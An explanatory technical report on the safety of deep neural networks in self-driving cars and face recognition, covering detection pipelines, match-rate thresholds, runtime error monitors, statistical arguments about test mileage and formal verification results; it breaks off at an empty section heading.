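# Safety of deep neural networks in self-driving cars and biometric authentication: benchmark accuracy, behaviour in use and runtime monitoring

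## How neural networks decide in a car and at a face check

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function built from many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights using examples, and in most products they then stay fixed. Self-driving cars use such networks to turn sensor readings into a description of the road and a path to drive along. Biometric systems, which check identity from features of the body, use them to measure how similar two faces are.

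The neural networks used in self-driving cars and face checks score very well on benchmarks, which are standard test collections with known answers, but in use they have made errors that nobody foresaw from the scores. One response is runtime characterisation, which means measuring a network during inference (a single run on a single input) to judge whether to trust that result. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat the network as untrustworthy from the outset and put a separate safety monitor beside it. The evidence on whether cars and face checks need such new methods is hard to interpret without some idea of what the networks compute.

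### From a lidar frame to a path

A self-driving car usually carries several kinds of sensor. Waymo (2024) announced a set for its robotaxis with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, which have overlapping views out to 500 metres. A lidar measures distance directly by bouncing laser light off its surroundings. Its output is a point cloud, a list of places where the light hit something.

Companies publish little about the inside of their current networks, so an open research system is a better example. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) describes a detector called CenterPoint, which was tested on recordings released by Waymo. The lidar in these recordings produces about 180,000 points every tenth of a second, each with three coordinates and a reflectance. CenterPoint first sorts the points into a grid of small boxes, 10 by 10 by 15 centimetres in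 one version. The grid covers an area about 150 metres square and 6 metres high, so it contains about 90 million boxes, nearly all of them empty. The first layers of the network turn the filled boxes into a map seen from above. Each location on the map holds a list of activations, the intermediate numbers that the network's units produce for a given input.

Further layers use this map to compute a heatmap for each class of object, such as vehicles or pedestrians, with values between 0 and 1. Wherever a value is higher than its eight neighbours, CenterPoint places an object's centre there and uses the value as a confidence score. Other outputs at the same spot give the object's size, heading, height above ground and velocity. A short second stage uses the map values at the four sides of the proposed box to correct the box and compute a second confidence score. The final confidence is the geometric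 mean of the two scores, so 0.81 and 0.64 give 0.72.

The frame is now a list of entries such as "vehicle, 23 metres ahead, moving at 8 metres a second, confidence 0.72". A driving system normally drops entries below a minimum confidence, so a pedestrian detected with lower confidence is missing from every later step.

Tracking links the lists of objects from successive frames. CenterPoint uses each object's estimated velocity to work out where it was one frame earlier, then matches that position to the nearest tracked object. If an object goes undetected, the software continues its track at the last known velocity for up to three frames before deleting the track, so a single missed frame does little harm. Detection and tracking together ran at 11 frames a second on the Waymo recordings, barely faster than the lidar supplies them.

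*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order of the remaining steps: a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Meanwhile, other networks find the lanes and the open road, and a fusion step merges their results with the object list. An error in one stage affects the stages after it. If the detector gets a cyclist's heading wrong, the forecast will put the cyclist in the wrong place, and even a planner that works perfectly will steer the car to avoid that place instead of the cyclist's real path.

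### Where end-to-end driving differs

Engineers call this chain of separate parts a modular pipeline. They can test, debug and replace each part on its own. The drawback is that the planner receives only a summary from the earlier modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that such summaries can be late or leave out information that was in the original sensor data.

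In end-to-end driving, developers train the whole system together, from sensor input to a trajectory or to steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial shift to this approach to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in remarks reported by Teslarati that the gradients, the correction signals used in training, flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

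Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end even if it computes objects, maps or occupied space along the way, as long as training shapes those intermediate results to improve the final plan. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo similarly says that the term describes a way of training that also works for a network with several modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system. A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both outputs to produce forecasts and trajectories. During training, correction signals pass through the whole system, but engineers can still inspect the list of objects.

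That list matters for safety work because, if a car heads for a pedestrian, engineers can use it to tell whether the detector missed the person or the planner mishandled a correct detection. If a network produces no such list, they have only its activations and the final path to examine. Waymo makes this argument publicly. Its head of onboard software told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo competes with the companies that build them. Nebot and Berrio Perez take a more favourable view and report that end-to-end networks had begun to beat modular stacks on performance and passenger comfort by 2024–2025. Neither measure establishes which design fails more safely.

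### From a photograph to a match

A face check starts with a detector that finds the face in the image. Software then rotates, crops and shrinks the picture so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. The recognition network converts this picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that serves as coordinates for the face. Training adjusts the network so that images of the same person get embeddings close together and images of different people get embeddings far apart. One widely used training collection holds about 5.2 million images of 93,431 people. A traveller at a border gate will normally not be among them, so the system relies on the network to group and separate new faces in the same way.

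To compare two images, the software computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings. With embeddings a and b scaled to length 1, this is

s(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

where d is the number of coordinates. The result lies between −1 and 1. In a toy case with two coordinates, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the system declares a match.

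A system that runs this comparison once, against one claimed identity, performs verification, or 1:1 matching. A phone compares its user with the enrolled owner. A bank that opens an account online compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and a border gate compares the traveller with the image in the passport. Two things can go wrong, and each has its own rate:

FMR(τ) = comparisons of different people with s ≥ τ ÷ all comparisons of different people

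FNMR(τ) = comparisons of the same person with s < τ ÷ all comparisons of the same person

FMR is the false match rate, which lets strangers in. FNMR is the false non-match rate, which turns rightful users away. A higher threshold lowers FMR and raises FNMR, so neither number means much without the other. The usual practice, as Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, set it out, is to fix a target α for the false match rate, choose the lowest threshold that meets it, and report the FNMR there:

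τ(α) = min { τ : FMR(τ) ≤ α }

This threshold is the operating point. Suppose a tester has a million scores from pairs of different people. The threshold is the hundredth-highest score if the target false-match rate is one in 10,000, but the highest score if the target is one in a million, so one unusually similar pair can change it. Dai and colleagues note that reports on public benchmarks mostly use one in 10,000, whereas NIST, the US standards institute that tests face-recognition algorithms, uses one in a million for its visa and border tests. Two products advertised as "99% accurate" may therefore have been measured at different false-match rates.

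### One face against a whole database

Identification, or 1:N search, compares one image with all N people enrolled in a database, called a gallery. The person in the image may not be in the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives separate error rates for this task. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right entry at or above the threshold.

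Search is harder because every enrolled person is another chance for a false match. If the comparisons were independent, which real ones are not quite, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match when a face is compared with a boarding gate's gallery of 300 passengers is 0.03%. With the same network and threshold, the chance rises to 63% for a gallery of a million people. An FMR of one in 100 million lowers that to about 1%, and Dai and colleagues mention this rate as a possible requirement for large galleries.

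Police often use search differently. NIST distinguishes automated uses, such as aircraft boarding, from investigations after a crime. Automated uses need a strict threshold because people seldom step in. In an investigation, a human reviewer looks through the most similar faces. An investigative search can run without a threshold, in which case it returns a list of candidates even if the person in the image was never enrolled, and the reviewer must decide whether any of them match.

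### Training, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

During training, the network processes an example, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This process repeats many times. Developers hold back some data as a test set because a network can do well on the examples it was trained on without doing well on others. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset, 700 of the 1,000 recorded sequences are for training, 150 for validation (choosing between versions of a network) and 150 for testing. A face benchmark should likewise contain no one from the training data, but Dai and colleagues found widely used collections that break this rule.

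Networks that sort inputs into classes usually end with a step called softmax. It turns the raw scores z₁ to z_k for the k classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

Softmax converts raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "stop sign", "yield sign" and "speed limit" into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the system reports "stop sign" with 94% confidence. This figure is calculated from the scores alone, and it can be taken to mean that 94 out of 100 such answers are right only if someone has checked this on similar inputs. The three numbers also add up to 1 for every input, so the system would divide the whole probability among the three road signs even if the picture showed a pizza advertisement. When a face system makes a comparison, it produces only a similarity score, with no softmax confidence, and NIST warns that this score is not the probability of a match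 either.

What counts in use is how often the network errs on the inputs it actually meets. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, write this as a sum over all possible inputs x:

error in use = Σ [1 if the output for x is wrong, otherwise 0] × Op(x)

Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x occurs in operation. A test set estimates this sum well only if its inputs occur in roughly the same proportions as in operation. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to develop the network and the data it meets in use, such as when a network developed on summer recordings meets snow, or one developed on passport photographs meets dim webcam images. A car can also cause the shift itself. Guan and colleagues describe how a network trained to imitate good drivers makes a small error and reaches a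 position that good drivers rarely occupy. It has little training data for such positions, so its next error is likely to be larger.

Distribution shift concerns a whole stream of data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single case from a source unlike the training data, such as a carnival float on a road or a drawing held up to a face scanner. The network still returns an output, because its function is defined for any image of the right size. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. The change can be too small for a person to notice, and the network can be highly confident in its wrong output. Nesti and colleagues note that attackers can also work in the physical world, using printed patches or specially shaped objects.

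### Measuring whether a monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a network in use and raises an alarm when an output may be wrong. Many monitors compute a suspicion score for each output and give the alarm above some level. Recall is the share of real errors that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags by mistake. (Face-recognition testers also use "false alarm rate" for false positives in a 1:N search, which is a different quantity.)

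In an invented example of eight detections, the monitor gives the three wrong ones scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five correct ones scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Alarm at or above | Errors flagged | Correct results flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

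AUROC summarises performance across all possible alarm levels in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct result. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs. The error has the higher score in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

A monitor with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because errors are rare. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 90 errors but also flags 4,995 correct results. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, so a car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous.

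### What "unpredictable" can mean

People often call neural networks unpredictable, and the word covers at least three problems: a network can make a wrong decision, it can miss its deadline, or something can interfere with the computation itself. *CPT*, by Liu, Wang and Shi, distinguishes the first two.

A neural network can make errors that nobody foresaw without any randomness. Once its weights are fixed, the same input gives the same output each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Its errors are hard to foresee because testers can try only a vanishing fraction of the possible inputs. The number of possible colour images of only 112 by 112 pixels, for example, has more than 90,000 digits. There is also no short rule for predicting what the network will return for the untested inputs, so engineers have to run it to find out. Chance comes from the world, which determines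 the image that arrives next. Zhao and colleagues speak of "apparent non-determinism", and the word "apparent" matters because the network only seems random. Engineers who have stored the exact input can usually reproduce an error afterwards. However, running the same network twice on the same frame won't reveal a mistake, because the second run will repeat it.

A correct output can also come too late. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so even an accurate description of the road can be out of date by the time the network has computed it. The same delay at a border gate would make the queue slightly longer. Delays vary because some detectors do more work in crowded scenes, and because, as Nesti and colleagues explain, the usual software and graphics processors are designed for a good average speed and guarantee little about the worst case.

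Finally, the computation may differ from the one the developers tested. The weights are meant to stay fixed, but a hardware fault can flip a bit in the memory that stores them. In the common 32-bit number format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Intruders can also do damage through the software around the network, which Nesti and colleagues describe as a large body of code with many outside libraries, written without the practices required in safety-critical engineering. Memory checks can address flipped bits, but recognition errors, such as mistaking a snowbank for a truck, need a different remedy, such as retraining on more snow scenes.

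### Checks before deployment and checks during inference

Before a system goes into service, developers can look for these problems by scoring it on test sets, searching for inputs that make it fail, and sometimes proving mathematically that its output stays the same for all small changes to a given input. Engineers also call such proofs verification, a separate use of the term from 1:1 face matching. Waymo also uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, and an automated "Critic" that searches driving logs for poor behaviour so that engineers can correct it in a later version.

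A check during inference examines one input while the car is moving or the traveller is waiting. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard validation layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the separation may be incomplete. The layer is partly AI, and according to the company's 2025 account, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Waymo does not report in either account how often the layer blocks a trajectory or fails to block one it should.

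At a face check, software can reject a blurred or badly lit image before comparing faces. The match threshold is part of the decision itself, so it provides no such safeguard, and the system accepts a stranger who scores above it.

Laboratory testing differs from runtime monitoring mainly in that the tester knows what each image shows and can count the errors. A monitor in a moving car has no correct answers to compare against, and if it could work them out reliably, the car could use them instead of the network's. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as activations unlike any in the training data or a planned path that runs through a solid object.

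## What a test score can and cannot prove

Testers know the right answer for every test image, so they can count a network's errors exactly. To predict from that count how often the network will err on the road or at a border gate, they have to assume that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If so, the share of errors in the test is an unbiased estimate of the error in use as Zhao and colleagues define it, and the uncertainty shrinks as the test grows. In face recognition, the people in the test must also be new to the network, and some benchmarks don't meet this condition.

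A larger test does not help if the test data and the data in use have different distributions. For example, a hypothetical detector might miss 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If 2% of the pedestrians in the test appear in night scenes, the overall miss rate is 0.2%. In a robotaxi service where 40% of pedestrians appear at night, it is 2.1%, but a test a hundred times larger with the original mix would still give 0.2%. Engineers who know the mix in use can correct the test result by reweighting the groups, but only if every group appears in the test.

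*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools that prove properties of networks. One of the contest's networks was trained on German photographs to classify traffic signs. It classified 96.45% of German test images correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, although its developers had removed the sign types that the countries do not share.

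The assumption also fails when an attacker chooses the input. A low average error rate gives no protection against such an attack, because the attacker looks for a face or a sticker that makes the network err.

### The rule of three and the road-death problem

Suppose the assumption holds and a system passes n independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate p is probably low, but it need not be zero. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper limit, the tester finds the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

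(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to cars by treating every mile as a trial. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

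The answer depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles, and at 99% about 420 million. A single death during the test raises the 95% figure to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for two harder questions, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
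|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. If the cars were 5% safer than people, it would take 215 billion miles to show it from death rates. The human benchmark also changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

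When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported more than 200 million driverless miles in 2026. That is enough for the injury and crash columns, including the 161 million miles needed to detect a 20% improvement in injuries, but not for deaths. Even if nobody had died in 200 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death.

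So the RAND argument holds up well for deaths but poorly for injuries, where robotaxi crash rates are now usable evidence. However, that evidence arrived after the cars were carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could collect it before release, and they recommended simulation, scenario tests and limited pilot studies to fill the gap. The calculation also treats the whole mileage as the record of one unchanging system, although Waymo has changed its software many times over that distance.

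### The rule of 30

Biometric testers have a companion rule for systems that do make errors. To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, a test has to record at least 30 errors. The number follows from the formula that Kalra and Paddock used in the second row of the table. If errors are independent, a count of x errors typically varies by about √x, so the margin relative to the count is z ÷ √x, where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. For a margin of δ, the required number of errors is

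x = (z ÷ δ)² = (1.645 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 30

With a margin of 20% and 95% confidence, the same formula gives 96, which is the number of deaths behind the 8.8 billion miles.

At a false non-match rate of 1%, observing 30 errors requires about 3,000 comparisons between photographs of the same person. At a false match rate of one in a million, it requires 30 million comparisons between photographs of different people. Fully independent pairs would require 60 million people. Photographs of about 7,750 people can also be paired in 30 million ways, but these pairs are not independent, because each person appears in thousands of them. One person whose face resembles many others could account for several of the 30 errors. The true margin is therefore wider than 30%, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the formula.

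A tester with only a million scores has to set the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million at the highest score, which is much less reliable. Even if the scores are independent, by the rule of three there is a 5% chance that the true rate at that threshold is above three in a million.

### Why clusters of errors matter

A detector that processes 10 frames a second and is right on 99.9% of them gets 36 of its 36,000 frames wrong each hour. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the errors are spread, which the score does not measure. CenterPoint, the lidar detector described earlier, continues a track through three missed frames, so a car with similar software loses an object only after four misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of four in a row from any given frame would be 0.001⁴, or about one such run in 28 million hours. If all 36 misses came together,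 the car would drive for 3.6 seconds without detecting the object and, at 50 kilometres an hour, would cover 50 metres.

Errors tend to cluster because successive frames show almost the same scene and a network with fixed weights tends to repeat its mistake. Counting frames as independent trials therefore overstates the evidence from a test. An hour of video might contain 300 separate encounters with other road users. If the detector handles all 300 correctly, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1% per encounter. Treating the hour's 36,000 frames as independent trials would give a rate below 0.01% per frame. A more informative measure would be the number of encounters in which the detector lost an object for longer than the tracker could bridge.

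In face searches, dependence between comparisons can change how many searches go wrong without changing the average number of false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million and with a gallery of a million strangers, that average is one per search, but the 63% chance of at least one false match holds only if the comparisons are independent. Suppose that nine people in ten never match a stranger, while the tenth has a false match rate of ten in a million. The overall rate is still one in a million, but only about 10% of searches go wrong. Nearly every search for someone in the affected tenth returns false matches, ten on average. The operator would see fewer failed searches than the 63% figure predicts, even though the system would hardly work for a tenth of the population.

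### Networks with equal scores can behave differently

More test data of the same kind would narrow these margins. It would not show what the network does with other kinds of input, because the training data often doesn't determine this. Suppose every pedestrian in the training and test recordings is standing upright. One network may rely on the outline of a head and shoulders, and another on a pair of legs. Both find 99% of the pedestrians in the test, but only the first finds a person in a wheelchair. Researchers call it underspecification when many different networks fit the training data equally well and get the same test score but behave differently in use. The random numbers that set the initial weights can affect which of these networks a developer gets. An update can therefore remove an ability that nobody had thought to test, even if the score stays the same.

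Ladner and colleagues describe two traffic-sign networks. The second scored slightly lower than the first on German signs, at 95.28%, but higher on Chinese signs, at 83.90% against 81.50%. Anyone choosing between them by their German scores would have picked the worse one for Chinese signs. The comparison is not clean, because the networks also differ in design and image size, and the developers present the second design as the one suited to Chinese signs.

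A test score also does not show how confident a classifier will be on inputs unlike its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers, a very common type, are almost always highly confident on such inputs when they are far enough from the training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

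In the proof, the input moves outwards from the origin in a straight line. There are only finitely many pieces, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless there is a tie, one score grows fastest and its lead over the others keeps increasing, whatever the input shows. With two classes, softmax turns a lead of 1 into 73% confidence, a lead of 5 into 99.3% and a lead of 10 into 99.995%.

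The theorem requires piecewise linear units, a softmax at the end, no two classes with identical weights on any piece, and inputs that can grow without limit. Camera images do not meet the last condition, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that arbitrarily high confidence cannot be reached with bounded inputs. The theorem shows how misplaced confidence can arise, but not how confident a car's network will be about a carnival float.

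Hein and colleagues partly remedied this overconfidence by training networks to give low confidence far from the training data. Their method searched near each unfamiliar input for the point with the highest confidence and penalised that confidence. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs fell considerably, while the error on the original test stayed about the same as with standard training. This makes confidence more useful as an alarm. It also means that two networks with the same test error can differ greatly in how they respond to unfamiliar inputs, so a tester would have to measure that response separately.

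### What a robustness proof guarantees

Formal verification replaces sampling with mathematics. A verifier tries to prove a statement about every input in some region, including all those that nobody has tested. If it succeeds, there is no need to observe the network on that region. The usual statement is local robustness. For an image x, a network f and a radius ε, it is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε

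where f(x) is the class that the network chooses.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs and four units:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The network chooses class 1 if c is greater than d. For the input (1, −1), a is 2, b is 0, c is 1 and d is 0, so the answer is class 1. If each input varies by up to 0.1, a lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and b between 0 and 0.2. So c is at least 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.86, and d is still 0. This proves that all of the infinitely many inputs in this range get class 1.

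With variations of up to 0.9, the same method fails. Now a can be as low as 0.2 and b as high as 1.8, and those values together would give c = 0 and d = 0.08. No input in the square produces both values at once, but the method treats a and b as if they were unrelated. A verifier can deal with this by splitting the problem at unit b:

- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, b is 0, so c is at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
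- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, b equals x₁ + x₂, so c = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, which is also at least 0.1.

In both cases d is 0 and the answer is class 1. Splitting the problem into cases like this is called branch and bound. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases.

The guarantee holds for every input in its region, but it shows only that the network's answer stays the same, not that the original answer was correct. It also does not cover the next frame, where the pedestrian has moved a little and the pixels along the outline have changed by much more than ε. A car cannot run the verifier on each new frame either. The competition allowed an average of five minutes for each proof about an object detector, and a lidar or camera frame lasts about a tenth of a second.

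### How large a network can tools verify?

The 2026 competition attracted 13 tools from eleven teams, up from the eight teams that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a year earlier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (inputs that break the claimed property). These are its results on some of the problems closest to driving and vision, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

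| Task | Network | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 300 units, 5 inputs | Ranges of aircraft states | 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million weights | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 18 proofs |
| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | Much reduced, for images of 52 by 52 pixels | Small bounded changes | 66 proofs, 6 undecided |
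| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million weights | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres | 93 proofs, 6 counterexamples, 1 undecided |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights, nearly all limited to +1 or −1 | Every pixel value by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 36 counterexamples, 9 undecided |

The number of weights alone does not decide whether a proof is possible. The tool handled every problem on the largest network in the table but proved nothing about the far smaller traffic-sign networks. In 36 of the 45 traffic-sign cases, no proof could exist because the tool found an altered image that changes the network's answer.

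The proofs about detection and camera movement are impressive mathematics, but they cover very little driving. The α,β-CROWN team designed the YOLO task itself. The network sees an image of 52 by 52 pixels, and the property requires only that it still detects the same object in at least one box with enough confidence. In MetaRoom the camera may shift by a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a microsecond.

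Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy or certainty. Ladner and colleagues list state-of-the-art examples for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.04% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A wider version classified 85.37% correctly, but the certified share fell to 60.28%. For changes of up to 8/255, the best certified share was about 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds for each image, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts on six such networks ran out of time.

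Verifiers are software and have bugs. In the 2026 contest, one tool returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another returned 955, and the winner returned one. Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones, and a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network. The contest organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

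### Why "pedestrian" has no formal specification

A verifier needs a precise statement to prove. Engineers can write one for the aircraft networks because the five inputs are physical quantities and the output is one of five turn advisories, so they can specify which advisories must not appear for a given range of positions. A camera network receives only pixel values, and the requirement that matters is "if there is a pedestrian in the picture, report one". To formalise it, somebody would have to write a formula that is true of exactly those pixel grids that show a pedestrian, including people in costumes, half-hidden behind vans or pushing bicycles. That formula could itself be used as the detector. Developers train networks on examples because they do not have it, and Gopinath and colleagues note that networks trained this way often have no high-level requirements at all.

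Local robustness avoids the difficulty by comparing the network's outputs on similar inputs. Another approach is to let a generator network define the images. In one competition task, Ladner and colleagues report, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that a second network reads the distance correctly. The verifier has to search only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The best tools settled 20 of 21 cases, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The requirement is meaningful for driving, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, in images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so it does not apply to a jackknifed lorry if the generator never draws one.

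Gopinath and colleagues instead extract a specification from the trained network. They look for patterns of on (positive) and off (zero) units that always lead to the same answer. In the four-unit network above, having a on and b off guarantees class 1, and this pattern covers every input with x₁ − x₂ above zero and x₁ + x₂ at or below zero. In realistic networks, a pattern that fixes every unit may apply to only one image and a few near-copies. Patterns in a single later layer cover more images, but proving that they always lead to the same answer may be infeasible for large networks, and the researchers then suggest settling for a high probability that they do. The bigger problem is that the patterns describe what the network does, right or wrong, so if it reliably mistakes posters of people for pedestrians, the method will produce a valid specification for that mistake.

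### Combining prior evidence with failure-free use

Development work, proofs and trouble-free operation all provide evidence about a network's reliability, and Zhao and colleagues combine them through conservative Bayesian inference. Their measure is again the error in use, which safety engineers call the probability of failure on demand. An ordinary Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any operating data arrive. Assessors seldom have grounds for assigning all these probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the usual default priors can make a system with no recorded failures look safer than it is.

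The conservative version requires much less, for instance only the statement "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

In this case it is easy to find. Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the system must not exceed. The most pessimistic prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

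confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If each mile counts as a demand, p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 300 million. The two 95% figures differ slightly in meaning, since the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief and the rule of three describes how often a method would mislead. The Bayesian method therefore saves a great deal of driving, but only for assessors who already have strong evidence.

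The result then depends on how the assessor justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues split the network's error into three parts. Some error is unavoidable, because even people disagree about certain images. Some arises because the chosen design cannot represent the best possible classifier, and the rest because training did not find the best network of that design. Careful data collection, design, training and verification should reduce the last two parts, and records of this work support the initial confidence. This is a reasonable account of why good engineering should count, but Zhao and colleagues present the link from development work to error as an initial idea. They also say that robustness proofs for individual inputs cannot justify a safety claim for a whole system. The 90% therefore remains a matter of judgement, and if it is too optimistic, the calculated result will be too.

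The published theorems also assume that demands are independent and that the failure probability and operational profile stay constant. Zhao and colleagues expect dependence between demands to matter little when failures are absent or rare, though they want further study. They regard changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for any argument based on past use, and point to early extensions of the method for changing systems and conditions. A robotaxi company that updates its software and opens in a new city changes both the failure probability and the profile, so it has to show why its earlier miles are still valid evidence.

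## Laboratory tests: driving perception and face recognition under changed conditions

Before a robotaxi company starts service in a rainier city, it can take recordings that its network handled well, add rain to them and run the same network again. Only the rain is new, so it must have caused any new errors. Face-recognition testers can also keep a network fixed and change the photographs, or the people in them. An operator cannot learn which changes cause errors from an overall test score, or from a robustness proof that covers only tiny pixel changes.

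### DeepTest and three steering networks

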